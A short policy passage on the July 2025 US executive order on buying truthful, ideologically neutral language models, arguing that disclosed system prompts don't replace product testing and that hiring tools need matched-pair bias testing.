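In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. An agency that receives only a prompt would still need to test the product, as the Grok incidents show. An agency that buys a hiring tool would also need to test it with matched pairs, because politically neutral answers don't guarantee equal treatment of applicants.
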